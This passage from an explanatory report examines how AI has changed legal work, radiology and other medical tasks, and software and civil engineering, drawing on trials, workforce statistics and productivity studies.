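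Some rules became stricter in 2026. UNC Law Library describes a state court rule that requires people to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A federal court in New York ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026). A client who tells a chatbot about a weakness in their case may therefore have to disclose that conversation to the other side, which is a practical reason to tell a lawyer instead.

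States also limit who may give legal advice. Arizona has let nonlawyers own law firms since 2021, but the advice must still come from someone licensed to give it. Public chatbots routinely give answers that may count as legal advice. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), researchers asked lawyers to look for possible harm in chatbot conversations about immigration, foreclosure and personal injury.

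A rule that requires human review doesn't guarantee a careful check. When the defendant in a debt case doesn't respond, an American court can rule for the creditor by *default judgment* after staff review the papers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that court lawyers in Los Angeles have four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. Of 188 cases the court had approved, 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, and 10% should have led to a smaller one.

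Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant that checks each requirement and highlights the evidence in the original papers. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The assistant improved human checking of routine cases, where hurried staff had been letting errors through.

### Jobs, pay and billing

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 865,000 jobs for lawyers in 2024 and 376,000 for paralegals and legal assistants. In projections published in 2025, it expected the number of jobs to grow by 4% over ten years for lawyers and to barely change for paralegals. This difference is consistent with AI replacing support work first, but a forecast isn't evidence that this has happened.

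New lawyers had been doing well. The National Association for Law Placement found that more than 93% of 2024 American law graduates had jobs about ten months after graduating, a record. In September 2026, Legal Cheek reported a "pay war" in London, with talk of £180,000 salaries for newly qualified lawyers. The pay war involves only a few rich firms, but those firms can best afford AI, and they would be unlikely to raise juniors' pay if they no longer wanted them.

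Demand for the work of large and midsize American firms also grew by more than 2% in 2024, and their hourly rates rose by more than 6%, according to Thomson Reuters. How a firm bills affects who gains from AI. Under the American Bar Association's guidance, lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend. If AI cuts a ten-hour memo to six hours at $500 an hour, the firm's fee falls from $5,000 to $3,000 unless it raises its rate. With a fixed fee, the firm keeps the saving until competitors force the price down.

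Cheaper legal services could also reach people who now go without. Worledge and colleagues note that about three-quarters of civil cases in American state courts involve someone who can't afford a lawyer, and that only 6% of people sued over debts in Los Angeles respond. Lower prices could increase demand most among these people, though some may use a chatbot and never hire anyone. AI may also create work on the plaintiffs' side if companies that buy debts use it to file more lawsuits.

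None of these figures separates the effect of AI from other causes, such as the state of the economy or the number of company mergers. The trials show that AI saves time on particular assignments, but they do not measure how many lawyers a firm then employs. Hiring figures also lag, because large American firms often choose students a year or two before they graduate. The figures for the class of 2024 therefore reflect decisions made when ChatGPT was new. If those firms recruited fewer students in 2026, the effect would appear in graduates' employment only in 2027 or 2028.

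## What has AI changed in medicine?

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought AI would interpret medical images better than these doctors within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals in many countries can't hire enough radiologists.

American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, or about 9% more after inflation. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists estimated in its 2024 census that the country had 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needed. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that his forecast should have covered only image analysis, and that it was wrong about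 timing but not direction.

### Why hospitals still need radiologists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. These devices move scans with signs of a stroke to the front of the queue, measure organs and mark possible tumours. But there is little evidence about whether they help patients. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and that researchers had evaluated just three by outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

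Most AI tools for reading scans look for only one or a few problems. Even if software detects every blood clot in the lungs, the radiologist still has to check the same scan for pneumonia, tumours and broken ribs, so the software saves little time. This limitation is probably temporary, because developers are now building models that report on a whole scan.

Radiologists also do much more than read scans. A 2013 study of radiologists in Vancouver found that they spent about 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as carrying out procedures, supervising scans, teaching and advising other doctors. If AI did all the interpretation and nothing else changed, a hospital system that needs 100 radiologists would need 64. Britain has about 71 for every 100 it needs, so even fully automating image reading would do little more than cover its shortage. AI would save less work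 if reading scans and advising surgeons formed a strong bundle, with radiologists still having to study a scan before giving advice about it.

Demand has grown faster than the workforce. The Royal College reported that CT and MRI scans rose by about 8% in a year, while the number of radiologists rose by about 5%. AI would have to raise each radiologist's output by about 3% a year to keep the shortage from getting worse.

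Some commentators give more weight to licensing, billing rules and malpractice law. Medicare, for example, pays American doctors to interpret scans, which gives hospitals a reason to keep them doing it. But billing rules can't be the main explanation in Britain, which still has a severe shortage of radiologists even though most of them work for a salary in the National Health Service.

Malpractice law may discourage doctors from using their own judgement. According to research that Bettelheim (2026) describes in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A radiologist who overrules the software gains nothing in court by being right, but has to explain a recorded warning if the decision turns out to be wrong.

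Rising demand and narrow tools probably explain most of what has happened so far. Legal barriers will matter more once AI can read whole scans reliably, because they could keep radiologists doing work that hospitals would otherwise automate.

### Two readers or one

The best evidence for splitting medical work by case comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram. The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes this as repetitive work on hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

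The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could select the mammograms that need a second reader. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score, and after their own first look they switched on marks showing suspicious areas.

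| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The best check on whether a single reader misses dangerous tumours is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the true difference could be anything from 35% fewer to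 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the trial shows that screening with AI is not much worse on this measure, and it may be better.

Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at a later screening, and a few might never have harmed anyone. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade early growths that are most likely to lead to unnecessary treatment. Neither paper reports whether fewer women died.

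MASAI also can't separate the effects of sorting the scans from those of marking them. Sorting accounts for the lower workload, but the marks or the risk scores may have helped radiologists find more cancers. The radiologists may also have got better at using the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the gap in detection was smaller and not quite statistically significant in the first 80,033 women.

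The radiologists used their own judgment about the mammograms the software flagged. It labelled 655 as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were told to call those women back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They called back only 38.9%. If fear of lawsuits had led them to call back the rest, about 400 more women would have had further tests, on top of the 1,110 who did.

A 44% cut in readings also saves less labour than it seems to. If a radiologist reads 50 screening mammograms an hour, the 48,444 readings avoided would have taken about 970 hours. That is a little over half a year's work for one person, in a programme that screened 53,000 women. American clinics would save even less by removing second readers, because they usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram. The trial also used one company's software and one type of mammography machine, and most of its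 16 radiologists were very experienced.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Since 2022, European rules have allowed the company Oxipit to sell ChestLink, software that can report a normal chest X-ray without a radiologist. It leaves all other X-rays to a person.

In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Louis Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on past X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. The software correctly flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' original reports. It reached that rate by flagging most of the normal X-rays too. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study, so a hospital that used it this way would still need radiologists to read more than nine in ten.

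It also cleared ten abnormal X-rays. These were fewer than 1% of the abnormal X-rays but about 8% of all the X-rays it cleared. Only one of the ten had a critical finding, and radiologists miss some abnormalities too.

How much work the software saves depends heavily on which patients are X-rayed. Nearly three-quarters of the Danish X-rays were abnormal, as one would expect in hospitals. In a clinic where 80% of X-rays are normal, software that clears 28% of the normal ones would clear about 22% of the total.

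A hospital can also set such software to clear more X-rays. In a 2024 study, Plesner and colleagues found that another company's product could clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of normal X-rays while catching at least 98% of the abnormal ones. But its mistakes were, on average, more serious for the patient than the radiologists' mistakes, which a hospital would miss if it compared only the number of errors.

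### When AI does better on the hardest cases

Under the forecast that AI will handle routine work and experts will handle tail cases, difficult diagnoses go to experts. Microsoft tested AI on such diagnoses in a study published in *Science* in October 2026 and announced as *Building Medical Superintelligence*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* reports that Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

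In the test, both the AI and the physicians had to gather information step by step. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient, after which the physician or AI could ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second AI had the full case file and revealed a finding only when specifically asked for it. A third AI accepted the final diagnosis if any difference from the published one would leave the treatment largely unchanged.

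Microsoft's system has one language model play five doctors with different jobs. One keeps a list of the most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests and one checks the others' work. In the 2025 version, this arrangement mainly saved money. OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly on its own but spent $7,850 per case on tests and visits. With the five roles, it diagnosed 79.9% correctly and spent $2,397 per case.

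The AI outscored the physicians by 47 percentage points on the very hard cases and by 33 on the typical ones. If that pattern holds in practice, a hospital that gives AI the ordinary patients and keeps the unusual ones for its generalists would be using AI where it helps least. The AI also got one in five typical cases wrong, so it isn't ready to handle those alone.

One reason for this result is that the hard cases involve diseases that are rare but not new, like porphyria, so the models could learn about most of them from the medical literature. Some of the cases may also have been in the models' training data, although Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent ones partly to check for this. A disease nobody has described would be a much harder test of whether tail cases will still need experts.

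The comparison also used generalist physicians working alone, whereas a hospital would send many of these patients to specialists or discuss them in a team. The results show that AI can beat a generalist with a textbook, so AI threatens generalists' role in difficult diagnosis more directly than specialists'.

Simulated cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. One begins with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever, cloudy lungs on a scan and an unusually high concentration of red blood cells. Someone had already examined him, run the first tests and decided that the blood result was worth mentioning. The gatekeeper answers each question accurately and in medical language, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or be embarrassed to mention it. If a physician or the AI asks for a test the patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result.

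Almost everyone in the hard cases is also seriously ill. Suppose two of every 1,000 patients with long-lasting tiredness have a rare disease, and an AI detects both but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would send about 50 people for unnecessary tests. Testing the AI on published medical puzzles can't reveal this problem, because they include no patients who are merely tired.

Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center came closer to real practice in a separate study, also in *Science* (April 2026), that included records from actual emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the AI outperformed the doctors at diagnosis. But Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the AI gave second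 opinions on written records and did not manage patients in real time.

Other research suggests that AI is weaker in the early stages of diagnosis. HealthDay (2026) describes a study in which language models were very accurate at the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible diseases to investigate. A doctor needs that list most at the beginning, when little information is available. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will talk to its system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

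### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has been doing the ordinary work of renewing prescriptions in Utah. American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah can waive its own rules for AI companies in a "regulatory sandbox" (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

Prescription renewals are a sensible place to start using AI. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello of Stanford notes that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time, and that doctors aren't paid for handling renewal requests by email.

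The pilot first uses fixed rules to limit what the AI can do. It covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The excluded drugs include controlled substances, treatments for attention deficit disorder, pain medicines and injections, according to the technology site Techdatorom. According to TechTarget, the AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. It therefore cannot handle new patients or new treatments.

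Within those limits, the system decides which cases to refer to a clinician. A patient picks a past prescription and answers clinical questions. The AI verifies the patient's identity, looks for reasons the drug might be unsafe, and refers uncertain cases, according to *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (Medical Economics, 2026). Doctors also review the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients. After that, the plan is for clinicians to handle only the cases the AI refers to them.

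*Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in early results from Utah's pilot, reviewing doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI in 91% of cases, and in 97% after a second review. According to slides from the State of Utah, the doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. When the AI erred, it was generally too cautious, and most disagreements involved only mild risks. The state still removed one drug from the list and asked an independent group to evaluate the pilot. Independent evaluation was needed because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, as Fierce Healthcare notes in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

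A review of 250 patients can't establish that the system is safe enough to work alone. Even if doctors found no dangerous mistakes, the state could be only 95% confident that the true rate of such mistakes was below about 1.2%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals a year could include 1,200 dangerous mistakes.

A renewal can also be unsafe even when the AI and a reviewing doctor agree on it. Suppose a patient's kidneys have begun to fail without causing symptoms, making a drug the patient already takes dangerous. The patient answers every question honestly, the AI approves the renewal, and a doctor who reads the same answers agrees. A blood test at an ordinary appointment might have revealed the problem. Yesil warns that such changes could be missed if patients skip these appointments. Utah could reduce the risk by requiring a recent test for certain drugs, and it already plans stricter requirements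 for medical records.

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the state should have demanded data on renewals before the launch (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Doctronic's only publication at the time covered 500 online consultations, and its diagnoses matched the doctors' in 80% of them. That result is weak evidence about renewals, for which a doctor has already made the diagnosis. Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the programme in March, but it continued. Other companies in the sandbox are starting to handle first prescriptions for acne, where the AI must also decide what to prescribe.

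### AI that writes the notes

Prescription renewal is a small part of medicine, but nearly every consultation produces a note. *AI scribes* listen to the conversation and draft the note for the doctor to correct and sign. This splits the work by task. Checking the draft is relatively easy because the doctor was in the room and can usually spot a mistake from memory.

AI scribes have saved physicians a modest amount of time in trials. In a two-month trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of working. Physicians with Nabla's scribe cut their time on notes by 9.5% relative to the comparison group, while those with Microsoft's showed no clear saving.

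For a doctor who spends two hours a day on notes, a 9.5% reduction saves about 11 minutes, which is too short for another appointment. But physicians used Nabla's scribe in only about 30% of visits. If all the saving came from those visits, the scribe cut the time spent on each of their notes by about a third. A clinic that used it for every patient might save much more time, unless the doctors chose the visits where it helped most. Newer scribes may also do better than those in the trial, which ended in January 2025.

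Doctors may value the scribes for other reasons. In a trial of 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin, also published in 2025, those who had an AI scribe reported less burnout. Less burnout could ease shortages if it led fewer doctors to cut their hours or retire early, although nobody has yet shown that it does. But physicians in the Los Angeles trial reported that the scribes occasionally made errors that could have affected care. A doctor who finishes the notes at the end of a long day may not remember the visits well enough to catch such errors.

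### Doctors, transcriptionists and coders

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 840,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons in 2024 and expected 3% growth over the following decade. The Association of American Medical Colleges projected in 2024 that the country could be short of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036. Neither organisation could account for AI as capable as today's.

Employment figures are a poor measure of AI's effect on doctors, because training places and licences limit how many there are. If a health system has 71 radiologists and enough work for 100, AI could remove more than a quarter of the work without making anyone redundant. The first signs of this would be fewer vacancies, shorter waiting times and perhaps slower growth in pay. Radiology doesn't yet show these signs, as pay is rising and vacancies persist.

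Supporting occupations are less protected. Medical transcriptionists type up doctors' recorded notes, which is close to a single task and easy to separate from the rest of medicine. The Bureau counted about 100,000 transcriptionists in 2002 and fewer than 70,000 two decades later. Most of that decline came before modern language models, as hospitals adopted speech recognition and doctors began typing their own notes. The Bureau expects the number to fall about another 5% by 2034, which looks like an underestimate now that AI can turn a doctor's conversation with a patient directly into a finished note.

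Medical coders translate those notes into the codes insurers use for billing. The Bureau groups them with other medical records specialists and expects this group to grow by about 7% over the same period. An ageing population will need more treatment and so produce more records, and these workers also correct incomplete files and help resolve rejected claims. But many coders spend most of their day assigning codes to ordinary visits. An AI scribe that suggests codes as it writes the note could take over much of that work, and hospitals would then need coders mainly for disputed or unusual bills.

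## What has AI changed in engineering?

AI has spread much further in software than in civil engineering. It's easier to find mistakes in software, where an engineer can test a change by running the program and can often undo it within minutes if it fails. A civil engineer can't try out a bridge before someone builds it. Civil engineers also usually need a licence to sign a design, while the law rarely requires anyone to sign off on software.

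### What coding agents can do

Coding agents now write new features, fix bugs, write tests and move old code to new systems. In SWE-bench, a standard test, a model gets a real codebase and a bug report and must write a fix that passes the project's tests. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, scores rose from the low single digits to nearly 100% in two years.

Newer tests are harder. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completes 63.9% of the company's internal database migration tasks, up from 42.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score on GDPx, which covers 11 demanding fields, with 19.3%, but they judged it bad at software engineering.

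Agents also do work that people would have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so it didn't save four years of pay.

Some companies measure AI's share of their code by counting lines, and others by counting *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that someone reviews before merging them into the shared code. The table uses figures from Anthropic; Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026); *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026); *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026); and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*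 (2026).

| Where | What the figure counts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% |
| Google, April 2026 | New code that AI generated | 75% |
| A midsize software company, April 2026 | Pull requests labelled as AI's work | About 90% |
| GitHub, a site that hosts code, September 2026 | Pull requests that agents started | Over 40% |
| Survey of 1,149 technology professionals, 2025 | Code that AI wrote or significantly assisted | 42% |

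AI wrote 25% of Google's code in 2024 and 17% of GitHub's as recently as March 2026. Even a developer who has AI write every line can spend the whole day deciding what it should write and checking the result.

### Are developers faster with AI?

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed their tasks, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The AI tools in that trial are now badly out of date, but the gap between the developers' estimates and the measured results is still a reason to distrust surveys.

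METR started a second trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026, calling them an unreliable signal (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger.

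In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents have at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. This estimate assumes each new line of code is worth as much as an old one, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

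Epoch AI had language models estimate how long recent changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would have taken without AI. By these estimates, the main contributors did more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or something simpler.

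### Why much more code leads to only a little more software

Someone has to review new code, combine it with other changes and release it to users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through these stages. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes, but released only 1.3 times as much software.

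The researchers explain the difference with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the later stages. In a simplified version with equal weights, where everything starts at 1,

output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3).

If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises only to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. But if people also became twice as productive at reviewing and releasing software, output would reach 2.27. A firm that already has coding agents may therefore gain more from faster review than from better agents.

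*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar bottleneck at 718 firms. Coding agents increased lines of code written by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of finished pieces of work didn't rise significantly, and the estimates rule out a gain above 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

### Who reviews the code?

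He and colleagues studied code review in more detail at one company, whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The engineers did so in ten months. He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to AI. They don't think developers merely split their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request got larger.

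| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Each reviewer's load doubled, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat. That is mildly reassuring, but this measure includes only mistakes that somebody noticed, and a flaw can go unnoticed in a program for years.

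AI also helped much less with old code. Adopting it raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DesignVerse found agents working on old systems without special guidance used the firm's own code less than 60% of the time. For example, an agent may write a new function for calculating tax when an engineer who has worked at the firm for years would know it already has one. If the tax rules change and somebody updates only the original, the new function will give wrong results.

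### Deciding what to build, and keeping it secure

People at Anthropic still choose most of the goals, and the company says Claude remains much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying out a plan. Engineers also choose a system's *architecture*, which is how its parts fit together. A poor choice may cause no trouble until the system has a hundred times as many users, so tests at launch can't reveal much about whether the architecture is good.

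Security is easy to neglect for a similar reason, since a customer can try out an insecure program and find nothing wrong with it. Endor Labs, a software security company, found that 82.1% of GPT-6 Astra's solutions worked but only 34.1% passed its security tests. At least 48% of the solutions therefore did what the user asked but left a weakness for attackers.

AI can also take over some of this checking. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer adds something to human checks.

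### What a software tail case looks like

In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. One part of its program was written to read 21 inputs, but another part supplied only 20. In tests and earlier updates, the rule for the 21st input was to accept anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The July update was the first to require a particular value for that input, so the program tried to read it and crashed the computer.

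CrowdStrike noticed the problem only when customers' computers began to fail. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff around the world had to repair many of the machines by hand. An experienced programmer could have understood the bug within minutes of seeing it, but nothing had drawn anyone's attention to it.

Once a failure is visible, AI may be better than people at tracing the cause. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of its training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting after another, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. Anthropic chose the example itself, but it counts against the idea that people will continue to handle unusual failures while AI does ordinary coding.

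Some programs run without crashing but are still wrong. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a physicist who supervised a coding agent and found an invalid physical calculation in a program that had passed its numerical tests. The physicist knew something about the world that the tests didn't cover, and engineers who design physical things rely on such knowledge all the time.

### Drawings, calculations and simulations

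Software took over much of the arithmetic in physical engineering long before ChatGPT. In *finite element analysis*, a computer divides a structure into thousands of small pieces and calculates the forces in each one. Engineers still decide which loads to include, how the structure rests on its supports and where the pieces need to be smallest.

AI can now do more of the drawing in engineering. GPT-6 Astra scores 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This task is easy to test because software can compare a drawn part with the intended shape, but an accurately drawn bracket can still be too weak.

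A simulation's setup is harder to check. In FEABench, a 2025 test by Google researchers, the best system wrote instructions that the simulation software could run 88% of the time. Current models are much stronger, but a simulation that runs can still describe the wrong structure. In 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord during a test, a loss of about $700 million. Its engineers had used finite element analysis, but they divided one critical area into pieces that were too large, so the model underestimated the forces there by almost half.

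Software can easily check some building rules, such as the minimum width of a corridor. After the fires of January 2025, Los Angeles adopted Archistar's software, which uses AI to check plans for new houses against local rules. Officials still decide whether to approve the plans. Such a tool can save weeks of correspondence over missing measurements, but a plan that follows every rule doesn't guarantee that the ground will support the house.

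### Site conditions and safety margins

Engineers usually know the ground only from samples. If a firm drills ten holes, each 10 centimetres wide, on a site of 5,000 square metres, the holes cover less than 0.002% of the surface. An old well between two of them won't appear in the data, no matter how good the AI reading it is. A builder may find the well on the first day of digging, and somebody then has to decide whether the foundations are still safe.

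Engineers allow for such surprises with safety margins. For a steel beam, American rules typically require

0.9 × strength ≥ 1.2 × permanent load + 1.6 × temporary load.

The permanent load on a beam is mainly the weight of the building, and the temporary load includes people and furniture. If each is 10 tonnes, the beam needs a strength of at least 31.1 tonnes, or 56% more than the 20 tonnes it has to carry. If an AI underestimates both loads by 30%, it designs a beam with a strength of 21.8 tonnes. The beam still holds the 20 tonnes, so nobody notices the mistake, but the margin has shrunk from 56% to 9%. The beam may fail years later under a crowd or a heavy snowfall.

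This also makes AI's safety record in construction slow to establish. Suppose one building in 30,000 fails each year, and AI triples that rate. A city with 10,000 AI-designed buildings would still have more than a one in three chance of seeing no failures in a year. A software company can learn more in an afternoon of automated tests, at least about the failures it has thought to test for.

### What the engineer's signature means

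In the United States, a licensed engineer must sign and seal the plans for most large buildings, bridges and other public works. A licence usually requires an approved degree, two exams and about four years of supervised experience. The engineer must have been in charge of the work, and can lose the licence for sealing plans without properly checking them.

Many mechanical and electrical engineers never need a licence, because states generally exempt people who design products for a manufacturer. The manufacturer is liable for a faulty product, and regulators test or certify some products, such as aircraft. Manufacturers can also test many prototypes until they break before selling anything, so much of this work is more like developing software than designing bridges.

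An engineer can sign off a design without checking it carefully. In 1981, two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. To make construction easier, the steel fabricator hung the lower walkway from the upper one instead, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm approved the drawings without recalculating those connections, and two of its engineers later lost their Missouri licences. The calculation was routine enough for a junior engineer to do. The change was a tail case only because nobody recognised that it affected the strength of the structure.

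### How software and structures compare

The forecast holds only if AI can do the common cases well enough, and software is closer to meeting this condition than physical engineering. Software agents can run tests and try again until their code passes. In physical engineering, AI can produce drawings and standard calculations, but there is much less evidence from real projects, and a calculation that looks right may rest on a wrong assumption about the site.

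Tail cases are hard to recognise in both software and civil engineering, but software firms have more time to recover. They can release a change to 1% of users, watch for failures and withdraw it. CrowdStrike sent its faulty update to everyone at once and introduced gradual releases afterwards. Builders can't test a bridge this way. Sensors and inspections can warn of a problem if someone checks the results and treats a crack as serious.

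Routine work is also easier to separate from a job when other people can check it with little effort. Programmers already divide their work into pull requests, although this puts a growing load on reviewers. Physical engineers have long given drawing to drafters, so AI could take over much of that work without changing who signs. Calculations are harder to separate because an engineer who signs for them has to understand their assumptions.

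Cutting junior training may cause more trouble in physical engineering than in software. A software firm short of senior staff can promote anyone good enough, but a construction firm can't replace a licensed engineer with someone who lacks the years of supervised work a licence requires. A construction firm that stops hiring graduates therefore creates a shortage that money can't quickly fix. But the licence also gives firms a clear reason to keep training people, and software has no similar requirement.

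### Jobs for engineers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics made these projections in 2025.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2024 | Expected change by 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers and testers | 1,896,000 | +15% |
| Computer programmers | 121,000 | −6% |
| Civil engineers | 369,000 | +5% |
| Mechanical engineers | 293,000 | +9% |
| Electrical and electronics engineers | 288,000 | +7% |

The Bureau distinguishes programmers, who mainly write code to someone else's design, from developers, who also decide what the software should do. The difference in their prospects fits the idea that a job is safer if it includes more than the task AI can do. But the number of programmers had already fallen from more than 500,000 in 2000, as companies moved work abroad and developers did more of their own coding.

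Young developers have fared worse than the occupation as a whole. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* cites a 2025 Stanford study in which entry-level software employment had fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while demand for experienced engineers held steady. It isn't clear that AI raises senior developers' productivity more than that of junior ones. A study by He and colleagues estimated gains of 27% for ordinary engineers and 42% for senior ones, but the difference could be due to chance. Firms may instead be giving agents the work they used to give juniors. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers that had early access to GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model did a junior AI engineer's work for about $100 over two days, compared with $200 to $1,000 a day for a person. A reader replied that a fair comparison should include the cost of human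 review.

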